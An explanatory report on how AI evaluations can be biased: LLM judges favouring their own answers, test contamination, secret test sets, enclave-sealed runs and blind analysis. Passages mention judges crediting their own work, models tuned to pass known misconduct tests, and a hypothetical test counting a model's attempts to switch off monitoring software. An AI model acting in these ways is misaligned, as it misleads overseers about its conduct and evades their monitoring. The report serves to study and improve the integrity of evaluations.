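Pombal and colleagues found that their judge models were slightly more prone to self-preference on criteria that deduct points for faults. This could matter for misconduct tests, where a developer would like its judge to find as few faults as possible, but they did not study such tests.

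### Preference or poor judgement

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies confused self-preference with a judge's difficulty in evaluating answers to questions it can't solve. Those studies typically took questions the judge had answered wrongly and counted how often it preferred its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. But when a judge can't solve a question, its verdicts on the answers may be little better than guesses.

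Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model to the same question. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the stranger's wrong answer 35% of the time, only five points can be self-preference. In symbols, for a judge *J*,

self-preference = P(J picks its own wrong answer) − P(J picks another model's wrong answer)

The correct answer on the other side stays the same in both comparisons.

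Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs of answers. They attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. For example, when GPT-4 compared news summaries, it had seemed to favour its own inferior summaries 49% of the time. With the control, it was 18 percentage points less likely to choose its own than another model's.

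The 89.6% reduction is an average that includes reductions of more than 100%, where a judge turned out to prefer another model's answer. It therefore understates how much self-preference remains in judges that do favour themselves. Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the largest models in the study, retained 31% to 40% of its apparent self-preference on each of the three tasks it judged (mathematics, programming and general knowledge). On general knowledge, it was still 19 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. These estimates come from 20 to 50 questions per task.

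Roytburg and colleagues do not dispute that self-preference exists, and they found that larger models tend to show more of it. This reduces the conflict with Pombal and colleagues, whose most capable judge also showed the most self-preference. Pombal and colleagues applied a similar control when they restricted GPT-5 to tests that both models had failed, and the ratio fell sharply but stayed well above 1. Most of Roytburg's judges were older and weaker than GPT-5, so the average of 89.6% may not describe the judges that companies use now.

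Self-preference can change the order of the models because it affects their scores unequally, whereas poor judgement mostly affects them all alike. A company that finds a high false pass rate on its own model's answers should therefore check the rate on other models' answers to the same questions before blaming self-preference.

### Hidden and visible names

Two recent experiments tested whether hiding who wrote an answer removes self-preference, and their results appear to contradict each other.

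Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the material being graded, so the judges saw no prose by any model. They gave ten models a list of 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model selected the 20 it judged most useful, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then graded the selections from 1 to 7 on four scales, including originality and coherence. The selections still differed enough for a simple program to identify which model had made them about half the time, against 10% by chance.

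Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But strong selectors, such as Kimi K2.6, received high scores from nearly every judge. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference at 0.18 points. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every selector the same scores.

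The result depends on that exclusion, which seems reasonable. A judge that gives every selection a six also gives its own poor selections a six, and the adjustment for quality can make this look like favouritism. An alternative analysis kept all ten judges but let self-preference differ between them. It also found no significant average effect, but it found large differences between judges. A company uses one judge or a few, so its scores could still be biased if its judge is among those that favour their own selections, even though the average across ten is near zero.

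Chae and colleagues then labelled selections as either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The "your own" label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the true source made almost no difference. The labels named no model, so the effect cannot come from a company's reputation. Six judges both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the "your own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the other label.

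The effect was less uniform when the ten models judged research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising physicians in ordinary prose. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it third, the difference is two places.

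On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight favoured their own answers. For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the same answers with the models' names visible. Showing the names reduced self-preference by 0.09 places.

| | Chae and colleagues | Ansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges graded | Sentences chosen from a fixed list | Medical answers in the models' own words |
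| How they saw it | One selection at a time | Eight answers together |
| Labels | "Your own" or "another", true or false | The models' real names |
| Self-preference without labels | None on average, after adjustment | 1.22 places out of eight |
| Effect of labels | 0.43 points out of seven towards "your own" | 0.09 places away from the judge's own answer |

The most obvious explanation for the first disagreement is that free text has a style, unlike the selections. A model tends towards certain wording, a certain amount of explanation and certain views about medicine, and the same tendencies affect how it grades. Removing the model's name from an answer doesn't change this. The simple program's success with the selections suggests that a distinctive pattern alone doesn't make judges prefer it.

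Style may not be the whole explanation, because the two teams defined self-preference differently. Ansari and colleagues compared a judge with other models and had no human ranking. If only one model uses a certain standard, both to write and to judge answers, that will raise their figure even if the standard is medically sound. For example, a model that is the only one to use a new treatment guideline will mention it in its answer and rank that answer highly.

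The effect was also smaller in simulated consultations, where the judges ranked their own model's performance as the doctor 0.5 to 0.6 places higher than outsiders did. A model's style may have been harder to recognise in those conversations, or there may have been less to disagree about.

The labels probably had different effects because "your own selection" directly identifies the selection as the judge's. A model's name is much less informative, since the judge may not recognize its own product name. A label may also add little to the preference of judges that already favor their own text.

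These experiments are reasonably consistent. An explicit statement of authorship can sway a judge, as it can people, so evaluators should remove it. This is easy to overlook in software that asks a model to review "your previous answer". But removing it will not make a company's own model a neutral judge of free text. Pombal and colleagues found a further sign of this on LiveCodeBench, where no labels were shown. They separately asked nine of the judges to guess which programs were their own, and found self-preference only for the programs that the judges recognised.

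### What the remedies remove

The most common remedy is a panel of judges from several model families. If one judge adds 4.6 points to its own model's score and four others add nothing, the five-judge average rises by only 0.9 points. With yes-or-no verdicts, the panel can take a majority vote, so a single biased judge can change the result only when the others are almost evenly split.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel made up of the largest model from each of five families, with verdicts decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to 4.2. At least two other judges must have accepted each failure that still passed, so some of the remaining excess probably reflects errors that were hard for any judge to spot. On IFEval, the panel did not clearly reduce the ratio for any of the five models.

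Panels help less when their members make the same mistakes. On tests that every model's program had failed, the five judges still agreed more often than chance would predict, so they tended to accept the same wrong programs. Model families are also not fully separate. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or because one learned from another's outputs.

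Results also depend on which models are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that other combinations changed the result of 18.5% of pairwise contests compared with a panel balanced across the four families. A company could describe its panel as "diverse" even if two of the five models came from its own family.

A second remedy is to exclude the tested model's family from the judging. This removes direct self-preference and makes it easier to detect. On HealthBench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B seemed to have no self-preference when the reference included its own vote. Its self-preference ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 once Pombal and colleagues removed its family from the reference. If a comparison covers models from every large developer, though, no major family can judge all of them without judging its own. The evaluator can give each model only judges from other families, but then some models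 face stricter judges than others.

Evaluators who have human scores can instead estimate the bias and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose. If the regression estimate of γ is 0.02, the evaluator subtracts 0.02 from the judge's scores for its own answers. The correction is valid only for answers and requests similar to those used to estimate it. Self-preference varied with the quality being graded and was mostly higher for open questions than for summaries, so a correction from one benchmark may be wrong for another. Evaluators also need a new estimate for each new version of the judge.

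Calibration on human grades needs fewer assumptions. Suppose a judge gives a model an average of 72 points over 2,000 answers. People then grade a random sample of 200 without knowing the source, and their average is 68, while the judge's average for the same 200 is 73. The judge is five points too generous on the sample, so the corrected score is 67. More generally,

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

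This removes the judge's average bias relative to the human graders, whatever caused it. But if the differences between human and judge have a standard deviation of 30 points, the sample of 200 leaves a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is larger than many leads on a leaderboard. Reducing it to one point would take about 900 human grades.

The evaluator must also make the correction separately for each tested model. If the evaluator pools the sample, the judge's bias towards its own model is averaged across all of them, and some of the advantage survives. Spiliopoulou and colleagues likewise recommend separating out the answers produced by the judge's own model family before combining human and model scores. The correction doesn't remove preferences that the human graders share, so a company that calibrates its judge on its own staff's scores may restore the bias it wanted to remove.

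Asking the judge to reason for longer doesn't seem to reduce self-preference much. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned on IFEval and saw no reduction. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results when they asked judges to reason step by step, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more.

### The choice of judge

An evaluator who replaces human graders with a model judge must choose the model, write its instructions and rubric, and decide how to handle ties. Four possible judges, five versions of the instructions and three rubrics would give 60 ways to score the same answers. Trying them all is easy because the tested models don't have to run again. Automation therefore shifts discretion, and with it the opportunity for bias, from the person who grades each answer to whoever sets up the judge.

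A developer can inflate its model's score by choosing a favorable judge, even one from another model family. In Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results, GPT-5's score relative to other models varied by more than 12 points, from 7.5 points lower with Gemma 3 27B as the judge to 4.6 points higher with GPT-5 itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 1.9 points, while OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120B lowered it by 2.0. If OpenAI had compared those two judges and chosen Claude, it could have gained almost four points while appearing to guard against bias by using a competitor's model.

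In 2025 Baumann and colleagues named a related problem in social science "LLM hacking". Researchers there use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. Different models and instructions produce different labels, which can change the conclusion. Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, and found that even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three. They also showed that a researcher who wanted a significant result could usually get one by trying a few models and rewording the instructions.

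Most of the errors they counted required no cheating, despite the name. A researcher who picks one reasonable model and one reasonable prompt can still get the wrong answer by accident. Developer bias arises when the choice depends on the result, for example when an engineer improves the judge's instructions only after a low score. This resembles the one-sided repair of unit tests, but a new sentence in a judge's instructions may change thousands of verdicts at once, including many that were correct.

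In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which uses model judges to estimate the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Anthropic reported a rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its own models made the ratings.

It is not obvious whether Anthropic benefits more from a high figure or a low one. A high figure is good advertising for Claude's abilities, but it is also a sign that AI development is becoming harder for people to supervise, which could bring restrictions. The experiments on self-preference don't apply directly either, because they measured how judges grade the quality of an answer. Deciding whether Claude or a person led a project is a different task, although a judge that gives its own work too much credit could also get that wrong.

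If the judge were equally generous every month, it would distort the level of the index more than the rise. Changing the judge or its instructions between February and August would be more serious, because that alone could produce a rise. Anthropic could test for both problems by having outside people and other companies' models score a random sample of the same work records, without showing them which month each record came from.

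## Secret test items and sealed execution

If the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the score partly measures memory. Scoring with fixed code or an unbiased judge can't show whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it.

Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of new questions and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the benchmark. Its score is then

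score = c + (1 − c)·p

A model that solves 50% of new questions but has memorised a quarter of the benchmark scores 62.5%, which ranks it above a stronger model that solves 60% and has memorised nothing.

Test items can contaminate a model's training data without anyone acting in bad faith. Developers train models on text from the web, which contains copies and translations of many benchmarks. Researchers can also leak items by accident when they test a model that runs on its developer's servers. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked items to OpenAI this way, about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The terms of use did not rule out training on those items, although the survey does not show that OpenAI did so. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence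 of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and another that found that larger models gain more from contamination.

Developers decide how thoroughly to search their training data for test items. A thorough search will usually lower the model's score, and outsiders can't check how thorough the search was. On a misconduct test, a developer that has seen the prompts could train its model to refuse those particular requests while it still complies with similar ones.

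### A hidden test set, step by step

The ARC Prize Foundation writes its own puzzles and tests them on people. It publishes some so that developers can learn the format, and holds back the rest. To test a commercial model, it sends held-back puzzles to the developer's servers, scores the answers itself and gives the developer a score.

The foundation calls these puzzles "semi-private" because every test sends them, in readable form, through the developer's computers. The foundation has to trust the developer not to keep them or train on them. It also has a fully private set for a contest in which entrants submit programs that run without an internet connection. Companies rarely hand over their leading models, so the best-protected puzzles can't be used to test the models that attract the most interest.

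Rajore and colleagues compare five ways to run a model on secret items. They differ in who has to be trustworthy:

| Arrangement | Who can read the items | Who can read the model | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model on its own servers | Benchmark owner, developer | Developer | The developer |
| The benchmark owner downloads an open model | Benchmark owner | Anyone | The benchmark owner |
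| A third party receives both | Benchmark owner, third party | Developer, third party | The third party |
| Secure hardware receives both | Benchmark owner | Developer | The hardware's maker |
| Both sides compute jointly on encrypted data | Benchmark owner | Developer, though both know its general design | Both sides, to follow the procedure |

Hiding the items doesn't stop a developer from training for the test. A company can study the published puzzles, generate thousands of similar ones and train its model on them. The score will rise even if no hidden item leaks, and it may overstate how well the model reasons about other kinds of problems. Closing off one choice can thus shift bias to another, in this case from collecting test items to imitating them.

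### Proteins with unpublished shapes

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has used hidden answers since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, laboratories that have found a protein's shape, or expect to soon, give CASP's organisers the sequence of amino acids but not the shape. Entrants predict the shape before a deadline. Independent assessors, who know the entrants only by number, then compare the predictions with the laboratory's result.

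CASP combines hidden answers with blinded assessment. Assessors see a number in place of each group's name, but they can still recognise a group whose predictions are far better than everyone else's, as DeepMind's were in 2020. They have little room to favour it on a single protein, though, because CASP relies heavily on formulas that measure how closely a predicted structure matches the experimental one.

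Nobody has published the answers, so they can't have leaked into anyone's training data from the literature. The organisers need to keep them secret only until the deadline, and after each round outsiders can check both the shapes and the scores. Few AI evaluators have a supply of questions that laboratories will answer anyway, so most have to pay people to write new ones and then keep them secret for years.

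### What repeated scores give away

A developer that never sees the hidden items can still learn about them from its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject matter.

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half will score above 50% by luck, averaging about 50.6%. The entrant then combines these lucky submissions by taking their majority answer to each question. Their small advantages add up, so the combined answers will score about 61%, though the entrant would still score 50% on new questions. The inflation grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions.

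An engineer can do something similar unintentionally by testing many versions of a model and keeping every change that raises the score. Some of those changes improve the model, but others only happen to suit the hidden questions.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, limits how often entrants can submit. It also ranks them at the end on a second set of items, for which they have received no scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm instead limits what each score reveals. Let *B* be the entrant's best published score, *S* the score of the new submission and η a fixed margin. The rule, which they state for error rates, is equivalent to this one for scores:

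- If S > B + η, publish S rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and make that the new B.
- Otherwise, publish B again.

If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 71, a submission that scores 71.8 gets 71 again, while one that scores 73.4 gets 73. An entrant who sees 71 can't tell whether the submission scored 71.8 or 40, so they learn very little from the result. The published score can rise at most about a hundred times, however many submissions the entrant makes.

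Under the ordinary system, increasing the number of submissions from a thousand to a million could multiply the error by about 32, unless the score reaches its ceiling first. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, so the same increase multiplies it by less than 1.3.

Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. A new submission has to beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle did. A few entries in the top ten changed places, but the differences between their scores were small enough to be due to chance.

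The Ladder hides real improvements that are smaller than the margin. It is also less effective against an entrant with several accounts, who gets separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company gains the same advantage by submitting several variants of a model under different names.

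### The Kaggle evidence

Deliberate attacks show how severe overfitting to a test set could become, but ordinary contestants seem to overfit much less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random and, during the contest, shows entrants their scores on only one part. If entrants had fitted their programs to that part, they should have scored lower on the other.

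In most of the 34 contests that scored entries by accuracy, the average gap was two points or less, in either direction about equally often. Even the contest with the most submissions, more than 35,000, showed little sign of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues also looked separately at the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests, where fitting to the test should be most common. In one of these contests, the public scores were too high by only about a point.

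Five contests had larger gaps. One had split its items unevenly, one had thousands of recordings from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues don't rule out mild overfitting in the remaining contests, because many of the gaps there were larger than chance would predict, though too small to matter much.

Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason for this. An entrant who uses the score only to check whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark reused in thousands of papers. When other researchers tested the same models on newly collected images, the ranking remained very similar.

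This is reassuring for large test sets, but hidden sets for current AI models are often small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 items. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the whole FrontierMath benchmark has 338 problems. Its hardest tier has 43, two of them public, so one lucky answer adds 2.4 percentage points to a model's score on the 41 private problems.

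The Kaggle results also are not evidence about developers that keep the questions, because Kaggle's entrants could see the questions but usually had no easy way to find the answers. A company that logs a few hundred hidden questions on its servers could pay experts to answer them. For small AI benchmarks run on developers' servers, leaked questions are probably a greater danger than information leaked through the scores.

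### How a sealed run works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so even the computer's owner can't read it. This lets an evaluator test a private model on private items without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

Trask and colleagues describe how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the software they agreed to run. They send in the encrypted model and test items only after these checks. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result. When it shuts down, it destroys the key to its memory.

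*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public record, a statement signed by the enclave that links the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. A customer can later request proof that the model answering their questions is the one that earned the score. With such a record, buyers could have checked whether OpenAI's announced score for o3 belonged to the model it released.

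An enclave keeps out the computer's owner, but the developer's code runs inside it and could copy the test items. Trask and colleagues therefore want each side to review the other's code before it runs. Either side may hide parts that contain trade secrets if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Cryptographic proofs can replace trust in the chip with a mathematical check. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with a certain fingerprint gives certain answers to the test questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights, the numbers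 it learned in training.

Rajore and colleagues also tested secure multi-party computation, in which the developer's and evaluator's computers exchange encrypted messages to calculate the answers jointly without revealing either party's data to the other.

### What the prototypes cost

| Prototype | Model | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajore and colleagues (2024) | Llama 2 7B | Enclave with a graphics processor | 1% more time per item |
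| Rajore and colleagues (2024) | Llama 2 7B | Multi-party computation | About 230 times as long; 199 terabytes of messages for 5,153 items |
| South and colleagues (2024) | A language model with 250,000 parameters | Zero-knowledge proof | 46 minutes for each token, a word or part of a word |
| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Enclave without a graphics processor | 48 times the price per token |
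| Trask and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Enclave with a graphics processor | No measurement; they cite NVIDIA's figure of under 5% |

Most of the overhead in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave prototype came from running the model without a modern graphics processor, and they expect an overhead as low as fivefold with suitable hardware. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor. A signed score for a compressed model may therefore understate what the full model can do, which would suit a developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

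Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use. South and colleagues needed a 219-gigabyte file to produce each proof for a model many thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. The resources needed for a proof rise with the number of operations the model performs, which they say rules out frontier models for now. They suggest that a developer could prove only the answers that somebody challenges.

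The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the prototype most like a real commercial evaluation. In a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, the privacy organisation OpenMined used GPT-2, a five-year-old model, and five test items. Two years later, Trask and colleagues ran a proprietary Google model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts try to elicit harmful answers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

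Google, however, could not easily rewrite all of the model's software in a form others could inspect, so AVERI agreed to run code it had not seen. Google's cloud service also hosted the enclave, and other Google services signed and verified the report on which software was running. The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not conspiring against the evaluator. It is weaker when the cloud provider also developed the model, because it then has a stake in the result. Trask and colleagues, a group of 30 authors of whom half work at Google, disclose these limits. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

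Even a perfect enclave proves only that the stated procedure ran. If the answer key is wrong or the harness handicaps the model, the enclave will still sign the misleading score. South and colleagues warn that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could also run the sealed test on many versions of a model and publish only one signed score, unless the public record lists every run.

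### Who holds the FrontierMath problems

A secret test set protects a comparison only if none of the companies being compared has access to it. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, while its competitors had no such access.

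Epoch's contract limited what it could disclose about its arrangement with OpenAI. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch conceded that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also said that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

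A company that promises not to train on FrontierMath problems could still use them in other ways. It could choose between two versions of a model by their scores on the problems, or notice that many involve number theory and collect more training data in that area.

When OpenAI announced its 25% score for o3, Epoch had not finished the holdout set it would use to check the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on that set. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would own and see even the 50 questions in the holdout set, with only the solutions withheld. Withholding the solutions makes difficult problems less useful, but a company with OpenAI's money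 could hire mathematicians to solve them.

A set of 50 problems is enough to detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model's true solve rate is 25% on both the 50 holdout problems and the 250 that OpenAI could see in full. The difference between its two scores would have a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so contamination that added ten points could easily go unnoticed.

There is some evidence that o3 had not memorised the problems. The released model scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it, although OpenAI had access to a large share of the benchmark. Wholesale training on the solutions would probably have produced a much higher score. The result doesn't rule out subtler uses of the benchmark, and Epoch tested a different version of o3 from the one OpenAI announced.

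### Evaluators that also sell training data

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) discusses companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models on secret tests. Its main example is Scale AI, whose customers include developers of leading models. Such a company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its customers, and outsiders can't inspect the items to check whether it has.

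The tests could favour the evaluator's customers even if the evaluator behaves honestly. Experts who write training answers for one developer and later grade the secret test may prefer answers like those of that developer's model, as a company's own staff can.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered the same new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude compared the copies' answers.

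| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 11.6 points higher when GPT-4o judged it than when Claude did, although neither copy had seen the test. The simulation used only one pair of trained copies, and human experts may have weaker or stronger preferences than these models. But human experts could plausibly also favor models trained on their own answers, and keeping the test items secret does nothing to prevent that.

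Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators declare their financial ties to developers. They also suggest internal barriers like those between the divisions of a financial firm. A declaration warns readers about a conflict but does not remove it. A barrier could do more if it required one group of experts to write the training data and another to grade the test, though both groups might still follow the same company guidelines.

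### Checking items that outsiders can't see

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty items. Readers can see only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so they have to rely on Epoch to find errors in the rest. Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors quickly. The problems in SWE-bench Verified had been public since 2024, but OpenAI's audit of their flaws didn't appear until 2026.

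An evaluator can publish secret test items after a delay, as CASP does after each round. Outsiders can then check them, but any correction comes after people have used the scores. The evaluator also has to keep writing new items, and these may be easier or harder than the old ones. To compare scores across years, it would have to run the older models on the new items, which is impossible if a developer has withdrawn those models.

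An outside auditor can also inspect a random sample of the items. Rajore and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the items are faulty, a sample of 100 has only a 0.6% chance of containing no faulty item (0.95¹⁰⁰). If 42% are faulty, as in the original FrontierMath, ten items would almost always be enough to find one. This assumes that the auditor recognises a fault on sight, which is doubtful for research-level mathematics. The audit also reveals the sampled items to one more party.

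A dishonest benchmark owner could show the auditor good items and test models on different ones. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner first publish a cryptographic commitment to each item, which hides the item and prevents anyone from changing it later. The auditor picks commitments at random, and the owner reveals the items behind them. If the test runs in an enclave, the enclave can check that the items it uses match the same commitments.

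An auditor can sample the items to check whether they are sound, but a sample can't show whether the set covers everything it is supposed to test. For example, every task in a hacking test could be correct even if the test omitted the kind of attack the developer's model is best at. To notice the omission, the auditor would need a description of the whole set and an independent list of the attacks that matter.

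## Committing before the result is known

Hidden items and sealed processors control how a test runs, but not what people do after they see the results. Suppose a company compares its model with a rival's on 500 programming tasks, and a code scorer marks every answer without error. The company's model solves 305 tasks and the rival's solves 308. An analyst then notices that the company's model timed out on 20 tasks and the rival's on 10, and wonders whether timeouts caused by a slow server should count as failures. If she drops the timed-out runs, the company's model leads by 63.5% to 62.9%. Either rule is defensible, but nobody would have raised the question if the company's model had been ahead on the first count.

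Computers now run many neurobiology experiments and record the data, which protects those stages from observers' wishful thinking. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) calls the analysis phase the "Achilles heel" of such experiments, because people still decide which data to exclude and which statistical model to use. AI evaluations with automated scoring have the same weakness.

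### How far analysts diverge

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams used the same football records to test whether referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds (odds ratios of 0.89 to 2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

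For *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) asked seventy teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. The teams disagreed substantially about several hypotheses, and even those with very similar intermediate results sometimes reached different conclusions.

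The spread of these teams' answers shows how wide a range of results someone with a stake could choose from. The spread is not itself bias, because these teams had no product to sell. The range is probably narrower for most AI benchmarks, where the analysis may be little more than calculating a percentage, but it won't be zero.

*Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of software engineering researchers in which 69% of respondents admitted to trying several measures or tests and reporting only those with the strongest results. About 55% said they had set or changed their rules for excluding data after seeing how this affected the results.

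### Blind analysis in particle physics

Particle physicists use blind analysis to keep the result from influencing such choices. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example, Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, published in 1933. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked his machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

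The bias that concerns physicists often enters through "cuts", the rules for which recorded events to keep. A range of cuts may be equally good, yet each gives a slightly different result because of random variation in the data. A physicist who can see the results may settle on a cut that brings the measurement close to the expected value. She may also stop looking for mistakes once the result looks right. Roodman cites published measurements of the relative lifetimes of two particles that agree suspiciously well. Chance would produce agreement that close only 1.5% of the time. This doesn't show that any particular measurement was biased, and Roodman doesn't claim that it does.

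Roodman distinguishes three kinds of blind analysis, which suit different measurements:

- **Hidden signal box.** Physicists searching for a rare event know where in the data it would appear. They keep that region closed until they have fixed their cuts and estimated how many ordinary events should fall inside it.
- **Hidden answer.** When they measure a quantity precisely, the software adds a secret number to the result.
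- **Hidden answer and asymmetry.** Sometimes a graph would give away the result even if the number were hidden, so the software also distorts the graph.

The KTeV experiment hid its answer in this way when it measured a tiny difference between matter and antimatter. Its software displayed

hidden result = (+1 or −1) × true result + C

where a random number generator chose both the sign and the constant C, and nobody on the team knew either. Suppose that the true result is 20, the secret sign is minus and C is 50. The screen shows 30. The physicists then find a fault in one of their corrections and repair it, and the screen shows 27. They know that the repair moved the result by three units, which helps them judge whether it matters, but they can't tell whether the result went up or down, or whether it is now closer to what theory predicts. When they have settled every choice, they remove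 the constant and the sign and get 23. They must publish that number even if they dislike it. KTeV revealed its result to itself only a week before announcing it.

The third kind comes from BABAR, an experiment that compared the decays of particles called B mesons with those of their antimatter counterparts. A plain graph would have shown two curves shifted in opposite directions. The physicists reversed one curve and moved the zero point by a secret amount, so they could check the data for faults without seeing the effect. BABAR's members had reservations about blind analysis at first, but it became their standard method. Colleagues often review an analysis and demand changes before anyone sees the result.

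Blind analysis is harder when physicists don't know what they are looking for. In a search for new particles, a signal could appear anywhere, so there is no single region to hide. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. AI evaluators have the same difficulty when they search a model's transcripts for unexpected misconduct.

A hidden signal box would suit a narrower test, such as a search for attempts to switch off monitoring software. The company would like to find few attempts. If its staff read five suspicious transcripts and then tighten the definition of an attempt, they may count only two. They could avoid this by settling the definition on transcripts from an older model before opening the new model's.

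### Comparing two models with scrambled labels

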